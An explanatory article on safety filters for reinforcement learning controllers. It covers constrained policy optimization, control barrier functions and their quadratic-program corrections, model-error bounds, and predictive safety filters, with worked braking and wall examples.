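# Safety filters for reinforcement learning controllers and how they work with different learning algorithms

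## Reinforcement learning controllers and safety filters: the basics

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. The controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter passes the action on, or changes it if it could lead to a collision, a fall or another failure the designers want to prevent. Engineers also use filters with human pilots and hand-written controllers. Reinforcement learning controllers need them more because they improve by trial and error, and some errors can wreck the machine.

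Reinforcement learning algorithms use data in quite different ways, and a safety filter changes that data. One filter may therefore not work for every algorithm, and a controller trained with one filter may not behave well with a different filter or without one.

### How a controller learns from reward

The usual model of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action might be how hard it brakes. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

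A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution from which the computer draws an action at random. *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial describes the common choice for continuous actions, in which a neural network outputs a mean action and the computer adds Gaussian noise to it. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with a high expected return.

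Most algorithms also estimate how good a state or action is. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average choice. A network that estimates V or Q is called a critic.

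One large family of algorithms improves the policy by gradient ascent on the expected return J. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy network. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the transition probabilities, times the probabilities with which the policy picked each action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to θ then removes every term that describes the machine, because the machine does not depend on θ. What remains, as OpenAI's *Part 3* derives step by step, is the policy gradient:

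∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The update makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average and less likely if it did worse. It needs no model of the machine. But the expectation is over trajectories from the current policy, so the learner has to collect new data after each update. Algorithms with this requirement are called on-policy.

Off-policy algorithms avoid this problem by learning Q from the Bellman equation, in which the best achievable Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, averaged over possible next states. This relation holds for any recorded step, whichever policy produced it, so the learner can store its experience and reuse it many times. With a handful of discrete actions, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. With continuous actions, searching for that action at every step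 is too slow, so algorithms such as DDPG train a second network to output an action for which the critic's estimate is high.

The table lists the learning algorithms that appear repeatedly in research on safety filters. The division into on-policy and off-policy follows OpenAI's *Algorithms* and *Part 2*.

| Learner | Full name | Year | Data | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Trust Region Policy Optimization | 2015 | on-policy | stochastic |
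| PPO | Proximal Policy Optimization | 2017 | on-policy | stochastic |
| A2C | Advantage Actor-Critic | 2016 | on-policy | stochastic |
| DDPG | Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient | 2015 | off-policy | deterministic |
| TD3 | Twin Delayed DDPG | 2018 | off-policy | deterministic |
| SAC | Soft Actor-Critic | 2018 | off-policy | stochastic |
| DQN | Deep Q-Network (discrete actions) | 2013 | off-policy | deterministic: highest Q-value |

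When one of these algorithms trains under a filter, it is the base learner. The policy it produces, before the filter changes any action, is the base policy.

### Why free exploration breaks constraints

The policy gradient gives the learner no information about actions it has never tried, so the learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it, usually more than once. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a plain learner explores at random and executes undesired actions repeatedly. Gaussian noise makes this worse because it gives every action some probability in every state, so even a policy whose mean action is safe will occasionally sample an unsafe one. Deterministic learners have the same problem because they add noise to their actions during training to explore.

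A crash in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but mistakes on real equipment can do physical harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product on the factory floor, where some of the movements it might try could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt someone nearby.

Penalizing failures helps a policy learn to avoid them, but only after some have happened. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained SAC to drive a simulated car inside a walled square. They ended the episode at every violation, so a car that crashed lost all its later reward. The cumulative number of violations leveled off during training as the policy learned from its crashes to stay clear of the walls.

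### Limits on average cost, and limits at every step

The constrained MDP is the standard way to include safety in the learning problem itself. It adds a cost function, such as 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The learner must maximise expected return while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs at or below d.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, is the best-known algorithm for this problem. It adds the cost limit to TRPO. Each update looks for the policy with the largest expected advantage, subject to two conditions. The estimated cost must stay within d, and the average KL divergence between the new and old policies (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) must not exceed a small amount δ. The second condition is needed because the estimates are based on data collected with the old policy and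 are reliable only for policies close to it.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a real guarantee, though a loose one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to d comes to about 1,400 times ε. A version of the update with a strict guarantee exists on paper, but it takes steps too small to be practical. The working algorithm also relies on approximations whose errors push it over the limit, and it then needs extra steps to recover. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), that recovery is often difficult. Researchers have not given up on the approach, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's update.

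Even a perfect solver would leave a more basic problem, because the constraint limits only the expected cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint (leaving discounting aside). Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, distinguish this kind of limit from chance constraints and hard constraints. A chance constraint requires the probability of staying safe throughout to be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of failure. A hard constraint must hold at every step. Oh and colleagues adopt a hard constraint that requires the probability of never entering a failure state to be exactly 1. They describe it as the limiting case of a constrained MDP whose budget is zero.

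The difference shows up in their violation counts. On a task where the car had to reach a goal among pillars, CPO had the most violations of any method over the first 100,000 steps. On a task where it had to circle inside the walls, only plain SAC had more violations than CPO over 150,000 steps. This is partly because CPO learns slowly and had not converged by then on either task. CPO also allows some violations, up to a set limit.

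### Safe states, safe actions and the filter

By the time a system violates a hard constraint, it is usually too late to do anything, a difficulty that average costs tend to hide. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall, its only constraint is not to touch the wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, or 25 metres at 20 m/s. If it is 24 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not yet violated the constraint, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s.

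An earlier action made the crash unavoidable. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, again at 20 m/s, and its controller picks a new braking force every half second. If the car does not brake now, it will be 20 metres from the wall at the next decision, five metres less than it needs to stop. Not braking is therefore unsafe, although the car breaks no constraint during that half second. Braking at about 3.8 m/s² or harder for that half second leaves enough room. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap between the harmless-looking action and the unavoidable failure as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

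Control engineers call a set of states controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside, so suitable actions can keep it there forever. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safe set as a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. A safe set is usually smaller than the set of states in which the constraints currently hold.

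For the car, the states whose distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/16, form a safe set. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. This is the largest safe set, because from any other state the car hits the wall even under full braking. The margin is an example of a control barrier function, and a limit on how fast it may decrease determines which actions are safe. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but often useless. For example, a robot that stands still away from every obstacle is safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that never moves.

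A safety filter is then a map φ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. Oh and colleagues ask two things of an ideal one:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a, meaning that every possible next state lies in the largest safe set.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

A filter with both properties is called least restrictive. In the car example, it would leave a proposed 5 m/s² unchanged but would have to replace a proposed zero with about 3.8 m/s² or more. The correction is the difference between the proposed action and the executed one.

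A safety filter depends on a model of the machine. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a filter whose model is still based on braking at 8 m/s² will let fatal actions through. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including disturbances and measurement errors. Without such a model, no hard guarantee is possible, and a softer method like CPO may be the only choice.

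### Three meanings of "works with different learners"

The claim that a filter works with both PPO and SAC may mean that the machine stays safe under both, which is the easiest version to establish. If the filter returns a safe action for every proposal, a system that starts in the safe set is still there after each step, and by induction it never leaves. This holds for any learning algorithm, and even for random proposals, but it can fail if the model or the safe set is wrong. Oh and colleagues tested a filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it allowed some violations. They found no violations with a second filter, which simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and accepted the action only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe.

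The claim may instead be that both algorithms still learn the task. Safety does not guarantee this, as the parked robot shows, and the choice of learner can matter a great deal. The executed actions no longer follow the current policy's distribution, which Krasowski and colleagues warn might be a problem for on-policy algorithms. A theorem by Oh and colleagues applies to any learner that converges on ordinary MDPs, provided that the filter is ideal. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes, and their filtered runs all used SAC. Evidence about practical training times has to come from experiments, most of which use small simulated tasks. Krasowski and colleagues tested five learners on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They found that every provably safe method was safe in practice, but the returns depended on how the method changed the actions.

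The last meaning concerns whether one policy or filter can replace another without new training. Swapping policies under one filter seems safe. The filter depends on the machine and the failure states but not on the task, so engineers can compute it once and use it with any number of policies. Swapping or removing the filter under a trained policy is riskier. The optimality result of Oh and colleagues applies only if the policy runs with the filter it trained with. If the filter did all of a car's late braking during training, the policy may never have learned to brake, and without the filter the car could drive into a wall. A more cautious filter would prevent the crash but might also stop the car in places where it used to get through, and the policy would have had no practice in finding another way. No general proof establishes how often such failures happen, so engineers have to measure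 this by training policies with filters and then running them without.

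## How a control barrier function corrects an action

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. One example is the car's margin, which is its remaining distance minus its stopping distance. The action affects how fast h falls, so limiting that rate places an inequality constraint on the action. If the proposed action violates the constraint, the filter executes the closest action that satisfies it.

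### The barrier condition

Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action, and often model a machine as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the part that does not depend on the action, and g(x) describes the action's effect. Engineers call such a model control-affine. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

which the literature abbreviates as L_f h + L_g h u. The standard condition, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it, is

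L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. The function h counts as a CBF only if every state has some available action that satisfies the inequality.

The value of h may fall quickly far inside the safe set, where it is large, but it may not fall at all on the boundary, where it is zero, so the state cannot cross. Ames and colleagues trace this argument to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary. When α(h) = κh, safety also follows directly, because h(t) can never drop below h(0)e^(−κt), which stays positive.

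Some older barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. For the car, with speed v and braking b, ḣ = −v + vb/8, so the older rule requires the full 8 m/s² whenever the car is moving towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. The modern condition requires b ≥ 8(1 − κh/v). At 20 m/s with κ = 1 per second, the car must start braking 45 metres from the wall, and at 30 metres it must brake at 6 m/s² or more. A larger κ lets it brake later.

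A computer that picks a new action at fixed intervals can use a discrete-time version instead:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions…*, built their filter, RL-CBF, on this condition. The proof takes one line. Applying the inequality t times gives h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(s₀), and the right side is never negative if the system starts in the safe set. If it starts outside, h(s₀) is negative but the right side shrinks towards zero, so the state returns at least to the edge of the safe set in the limit. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses both properties. (Some authors, including Kushwaha and Biron, define the safe set by h ≤ 0, which reverses the inequalities.)

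Each version has a practical weakness. In the discrete version, the action appears inside h(sₜ₊₁), so the inequality is generally linear in the action only if h is linear. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a linear h can describe only obstacles with flat sides. The continuous version allows round obstacles, but its proof assumes that the filter corrects the action at every instant.

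That assumption can fail at low speed. Suppose the car is stationary 0.3 metres from the wall. With v = 0, the rate ḣ is zero whatever the action, so the filter accepts full throttle. A filter that updated continuously would intervene as soon as the car began to move. But if the filter updates only every half second and the car accelerates at 4 m/s², the car will hit the wall before the next update, because it needs only 0.3 metres and could travel half a metre in that time. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…* (2024) describes such states, in which the filter is inactive, and tests three remedies on real quadrotors. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions with an upper limit on the time between updates.

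The continuous-time theorem of Ames and colleagues assumes that the executed action is a Lipschitz-continuous function of the state, which rules out jumps. Exploration noise can violate this assumption, because a stochastic policy can propose different actions on two visits to the same state. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) extends the theory to discontinuous control inputs. The discrete-time proof does not require continuity, because it uses only the values of h before and after each step.

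### Finding the closest safe action

In continuous time, the filter solves the following problem at every control step:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² over u

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

where u_prop is the action that the base policy proposes. This is a quadratic program (QP): the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. Fast solvers exist for such problems. The linearity comes from the control-affine model, and without it the problem can be much harder.

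With one barrier constraint and no actuator limits, no solver is necessary. Let

c = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_prop + α(h(x))

This is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the constraint, or misses it if c is negative. If c ≥ 0, the filter leaves the proposal alone. Otherwise it executes

u = u_prop − c · (L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖²

The safe actions fill one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way to that boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of L_g h. Substituting this u into the constraint gives zero, so the filter moves the action just far enough to satisfy it. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) derive the formula for a proposal of zero, and shifting the origin extends it to any proposal. They also prove that the resulting action varies continuously with the state, provided that L_g h is never zero, a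 condition that the standing car violates.

The program should include the actuator limits as constraints. If an action has several components, clipping each one to its limit after the correction can undo part of the correction and violate the barrier constraint again. But with these limits included, the program may have no solution. Many filters therefore add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the right side of the barrier constraint to −α(h(x)) − ε, and add Kε to the objective. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues suggest a K as large as 10¹², so that the filter uses slack only when no action satisfies all the constraints without it.

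### A wall, step by step

An invented example shows the numbers. A point moves along a line, and its action u is its velocity, anywhere from −3 to 3 m/s. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the next position is x + 0.1u. There is a wall at x = 1, so h = 1 − x. With η = 0.2, the discrete condition is

1 − (x + 0.1u) ≥ 0.8(1 − x)

which simplifies to u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.8 the largest allowed velocity is 0.4. If the policy proposes 1, the filter executes 0.4, a correction of −0.6. The table follows the point while the policy keeps proposing 1, for η = 0.2 and for η = 1.

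| Step | Position, η = 0.2 | Executed u | Position, η = 1 | Executed u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.320 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.256 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.205 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With η = 0.2, the filter rejects a velocity of 1, which would have been harmless because it would only have taken the point from 0.8 to 0.9. A CBF filter is therefore usually not least restrictive, even if its safe set is the largest possible. Setting η = 1 makes the filter least restrictive in this example, but it also lets the point run up to the wall at full speed and stop abruptly. The actuator limits never prevent the filter from satisfying the rule here, because the rule requires a velocity below −3 only beyond x = 2.5, far behind the wall.

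### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the floor slopes, so that the point slides an extra 0.02 metres towards the wall at every step, and the filter's model doesn't include this slide. While the filter is holding the point back, each step changes h to h′ = 0.8h − 0.02. Over many steps, h settles at −0.1, which is 10 centimetres past the wall.

The overshoot follows a general rule. If an error of at most e per step enters the condition, then h′ ≥ (1 − η)h − e. Adding e/η to both sides gives

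h′ + e/η ≥ (1 − η)(h + e/η)

This is the original condition applied to a shifted function, so the system stays in the larger set where h ≥ −e/η. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound of this form for errors in a learned model. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues prove the same for slack, provided the slack never exceeds e in the larger set. Xu and colleagues have a similar result in continuous time. The safe set itself remains invariant under small disturbances that fade as the state approaches it from outside, but only a larger set is invariant under persistent ones.

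The danger of being slightly outside the safe set depends on what h measures. For the point, h = −0.1 means it is 10 centimetres outside. For the car, h = −1 metre means it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

A filter can avoid the overshoot if it has a bound on the error and subtracts it in the constraint. If the slide is at most 0.02 metres per step, the rule for the point becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.2, and at x = 0.8 the largest allowed velocity falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A bound that is much too large makes the filter more restrictive than necessary. With a bound of 0.05 metres on a level floor, the filter would never let the point come closer than 25 centimetres to the wall if it started further away. Most research on model error in CBF filters is about finding a bound that is both valid and small.

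RL-CBF estimates the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits an unknown function to measurements and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state. Each training step supplies a measurement, namely the difference between the actual next state and the predicted one. For a linear barrier function h(s) = p·s + q, the constraint becomes

p·(f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)) + q − k|p|·σ(s) ≥ (1 − η)h(s)

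where f and g now give the predicted next state, and |p| takes the absolute value of each component of p. The number k sets the confidence, with k = 2 for about 95%. Early in training σ is large and the filter is cautious. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the filter allows more. The cost of fitting grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng, Orosz and colleagues used only the latest batch of about 1,000.

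Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, argue that this use of k is incorrect and can underestimate the error, particularly when data are scarce. A safety proof needs the bound to hold in every state the machine visits, but a two-sigma interval describes only one state at a time. When they trained a simulated wheeled robot with the Gaussian-process filter, its violation rate was 12% in the first 50 episodes and fell to zero only in the last 50 of 200. They attribute the early violations to the underestimated bounds.

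Rigorous bounds exist, but they can be enormous. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) replaces k with

β = √(2B² + 300 · I · log³((N + 1)/δ))

where N is the number of measurements, δ the allowed probability of error, I a measure of how much information N + 1 measurements can carry, and B a known bound on the unknown function's norm (roughly, on how large and irregular it can be). With 1,000 measurements, δ = 0.05 and I = 1, β is at least 540, compared with 2 for the simple rule. A filter with such a margin would hardly let a robot move unless σ were tiny. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) derives a bound that needs less prior knowledge.

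The probability of error can also grow with the number of state dimensions. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2020) guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error probability for each dimension and n is the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.05 and ten dimensions, this bound is about 60%.

If the model is also wrong about how strongly actions affect the system, the margin depends on the action. The constraint is then no longer linear, and the QP becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex but harder to solve. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a program to have a solution in a given state. Whether a solution exists depends partly on the data collected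 so far.

A robust barrier function requires the condition to hold for every error in a set D(x). The error enters ḣ linearly, so if the set is a box, the worst case is at one of its corners, and the filter has to check only those. The guarantee is certain as long as the error lies in D(x). But Emam and colleagues build D(x) from a Gaussian process, as the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations, so the true error may still fall outside it.

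Disturbance observers don't need a learned model. The observer of Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan continuously predicts the state and compares the prediction with the measured state. At the end of each short interval T, it estimates the disturbance that would account for the difference, and it uses that estimate for the next interval. After the first interval, the estimation error stays below a bound that engineers can compute in advance and that shrinks to zero as T does. The bound holds with certainty and requires no training data.

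The certainty depends on two constants that designers must supply, one for how fast the disturbance can vary with the state and one for its size at the origin. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan found their bound very conservative in most cases, and suggest using a tighter one from simulations in practice. Simulations cannot prove that the tighter bound always holds, so using it gives up some of the certainty.

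### Where h comes from

Xu and colleagues note that if actuators had no limits, any h would be a CBF as long as L_g h is never zero, because a strong enough action could always satisfy the inequality. Real actuators have limits, and *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists finding a valid CBF for arbitrary dynamics among the major challenges of the field.

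For simple machines, engineers write h by hand. In adaptive cruise control, a common choice is the distance to the car ahead minus a fixed number of seconds times one's own speed. If h is the distance d between the car and the wall, then ḣ = −v does not contain the braking force b, so the condition places no limit on b. A higher-order CBF handles this by differentiating again. It defines a second function, ψ = ḣ + κ₁h, and requires ψ̇ ≥ −κ₂ψ. With κ₁ = κ₂ = 1, the rule for the car is b ≥ 2v − d.

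When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, h and ψ are both positive, but the rule requires braking at 10 m/s². The higher-order construction does not account for the brakes' limit of 8 m/s², so the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car in 25 metres.

One way to account for the limits is to start from a backup manoeuvre that stays within them, such as full braking. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine carried out this manoeuvre from state x. For the car, this again gives d − v²/16. The manoeuvre always satisfies the resulting constraint, so under mild conditions the program has a solution in every safe state. In a few cases h has a closed form. Otherwise the filter must simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

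Computers can also search for h directly. In sum-of-squares programming, h and the dynamics are polynomials, and software tries to write the expressions that must be nonnegative as sums of squared polynomials. A sum of squares is never negative, so if the software succeeds, the required inequalities hold for all the states in question. Engineers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control this way. However, according to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), finding and verifying explicit barrier functions scales poorly with the number of state dimensions, and the results are often overly conservative.

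These difficulties have led many researchers to learn h from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) surveys such methods, including some that use expert demonstrations. *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (2022) fits h as a Gaussian process, which makes its derivatives easy to compute. The paper's safety theorem assumes that the fitted function satisfies the barrier condition. A good fit at the sampled states does not show that the condition holds between them, so a learned h needs separate verification.

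Yun and colleagues learn the backup manoeuvre instead. They start from a small region around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system safe. They then train a backup policy with reinforcement learning to steer the system into this region quickly without entering an unsafe state. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup policy succeeds within a fixed time, and the filter checks this by simulating the policy from the current state. If training goes badly, the safe set is small and the filter is too cautious, but it does not become unsafe, whereas a badly learned h can let unsafe actions through.

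This approach kept both robots safe in all the reported tests, which used a wheeled robot and a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. It assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and that the control updates are frequent enough. The filter also checks the simulated path only at a finite number of points.

### When no action satisfies the constraints

An invalid h may go unnoticed until the machine needs an action that its actuators cannot deliver. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan tested their observer on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within 0.85 metres of a point, with at most 2 newtons of thrust per rotor. They chose h by intuition, without considering the thrust limits, and acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee no longer applied. The violation rate was 15.8% in the first 500 training episodes, 2.6% in the next 500, and zero only from episode 1,501 onwards. The observer's accurate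 disturbance estimate could not make up for an invalid h, but it kept violations far below those of their version of RL-CBF, which had a violation rate of 91.4% in the first 500 episodes.

A slack variable ensures that the program returns some action, but an engineer cannot tell from a positive ε alone whether the car can still avoid a crash. With the higher-order rule at 30 metres, ε is positive, the filter applies full braking, and the car stops in time. With the stopping-distance rule at 24 metres, ε is also positive, but the crash is already unavoidable.

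Barrier constraints can also conflict. A robot between two approaching people may be able to satisfy the constraint for either person but not both. Merging the constraints into one function may shrink the safe set and still does not generally guarantee a solution, according to *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025).

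A filter can leave a robot stuck even if its QP always has a solution. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar. Close to the pillar, the filter removes the forward part of the proposed motion. Since the proposal has no sideways part, the robot stops safely but never reaches the goal, which is called deadlock. The QP finds only the safe action closest to the proposed one at the present moment, which is why Garg and colleagues call such actions pointwise optimal, or myopic. Kushwaha and Biron list both deadlock and QPs with no solution among the open problems of CBF filters in reinforcement learning.

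### The cost of computing the correction

A modern solver handles a small QP fast enough for many robots. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because training often runs thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel, and each copy needs a correction at every step. Solving all these QPs numerically can take so long that CBF-RL, a method for training policies under such filters, allowed only one barrier constraint.

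Mestres and colleagues extend the single-constraint formula to any number of constraints. At the solution, some constraints are active, meaning that they hold with equality, and the others hold as strict inequalities. Given the correct set of active constraints, the filter can treat them as equations and compute the action by solving a small linear system. It can confirm a guess at this set by checking that every multiplier (a number for how strongly an active constraint affects the action) is non-negative and that the action strictly satisfies all the other constraints.

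Trying every possible active set quickly becomes impractical because p constraints have 2ᵖ subsets. In tests on random programs, Mestres and colleagues found that enumeration outperformed a solver only when the action had many dimensions and there were few constraints. Because a machine's state changes gradually, the active set usually stays the same from one step to the next, so their algorithm tries the previous set first and searches for a new one only if the check fails.

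In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the algorithm had to search at 8 of 3,000 steps. In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, the filter had 54 barrier constraints and 18 actuator constraints. It needed the solver at 112 of 2,000 steps and was 6.74 times faster on average than solving the program at every step.

They also trained PPO in 4,096 parallel copies of a simple two-dimensional navigation task with walls and round obstacles. They call the reduction in time per training iteration considerable, and it grew with the number of obstacles, but they plot the times without stating an overall speed-up. The explicit formula gives the same action as an exact QP solver, so it saves computing time, but PPO should still need as many interactions with the environment.

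## Other kinds of safety filter

A barrier filter needs a function h, and finding one beforehand is often the hardest part of the work. Other filters don't need h and instead look ahead with a model while the machine is running, or use an estimate of the future that engineers computed or trained in advance. These filters also differ in what they do with an unsafe proposed action, which strongly affects learning.

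### Why one step ahead is not enough

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put an early filter, which they called a safety layer, on top of a policy network. The layer keeps a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, below a limit C. It does not need a model of the whole machine. A small neural network predicts only how c changes in one step:

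c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

The network takes the state and outputs the vector g(s), which measures how strongly each component of the action affects c. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions before reinforcement learning began, and ten hidden neurons were enough. The quality of the data mattered more than how closely the network fit it. When they held one random action fixed for a whole episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

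Because the prediction is linear in the action, the closest acceptable action has a closed form:

a = a_prop − λ g(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a_prop − C) / ‖g(s)‖²)

A barrier filter with a single constraint takes the same perpendicular step. With several constraints, the layer computes λ for each and uses only the largest, so the result is exact only if at most one constraint is active at a time.

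Dalal and colleagues trained DDPG with this layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay between walls. They counted no violations in ten runs of each task. But the layer checks only the next state. If the car from the earlier examples were 30 metres from the wall, the layer would let it coast for half a second because it wouldn't hit the wall in that time, even though it would then be too close to stop.

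Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects and that their goal may be intractable in an arbitrary MDP. For physical systems, they moved the limits inwards. The spaceship's corridor was 1 unit wide, and the layer started correcting actions 0.05 units from each wall. A fixed gap is a crude substitute for a safe set because stopping distance depends on speed. The car needs 56 metres to stop at 30 m/s, but almost none at walking pace. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such layers try to prevent violations at the next step and guarantee nothing about later ones.

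### Predictive filters

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a plan that starts with that action and ends in a safe state. The idea comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger adapted the idea to learned controllers in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018).

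At every step, the filter solves the following problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖² over the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{L−1}

subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and x_{l+1} = F(x_l, u_l) for every step l of the plan
- every planned state satisfies the constraints, and every planned action is within the actuator limits
- the last state, x_L, lies in the terminal safe set M

Here F is the model and L is the horizon. M is a controlled-invariant set with a known controller that keeps the system inside it. The filter executes only u₀. The rest of the plan proves that the system can still reach safety.

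M can be small and simple. For the car, it can consist of the states in which the car is standing still in front of the wall. Suppose the car is 30 metres away at 20 m/s, the policy proposes not to brake, and the horizon is six steps of half a second. The gentlest first action that still works is 4 m/s², followed by four steps at 8 m/s² and a last one at 4 m/s². The car then covers exactly 30 metres and stops at the wall. (A least-restrictive filter would need only about 3.8 m/s². The plan needs slightly more because it holds each braking force for a full half second.)

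Half a second later, the filter can reuse the rest of its old plan. The five remaining actions bring the car to rest, and a sixth action of zero keeps it there. The new problem therefore has a solution, and by the same argument so does every later one, a property called recursive feasibility. It holds for any terminal set, because the filter can always drop the first action of the old plan and append one from the terminal controller. The system also stays safe if the solver finds nothing in time, because the filter then follows the previous plan until the solver succeeds again or the system reaches M, as Krasowski and colleagues explain.

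The horizon has to be long enough. With five steps, the car can stop from 20 m/s only by braking fully at every step, so the filter would brake as hard as possible even a kilometre from the wall. With four steps, the car can't stop within the horizon, so no plan exists. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing time, or find a larger terminal set, which brings back some of the difficulty of finding h.

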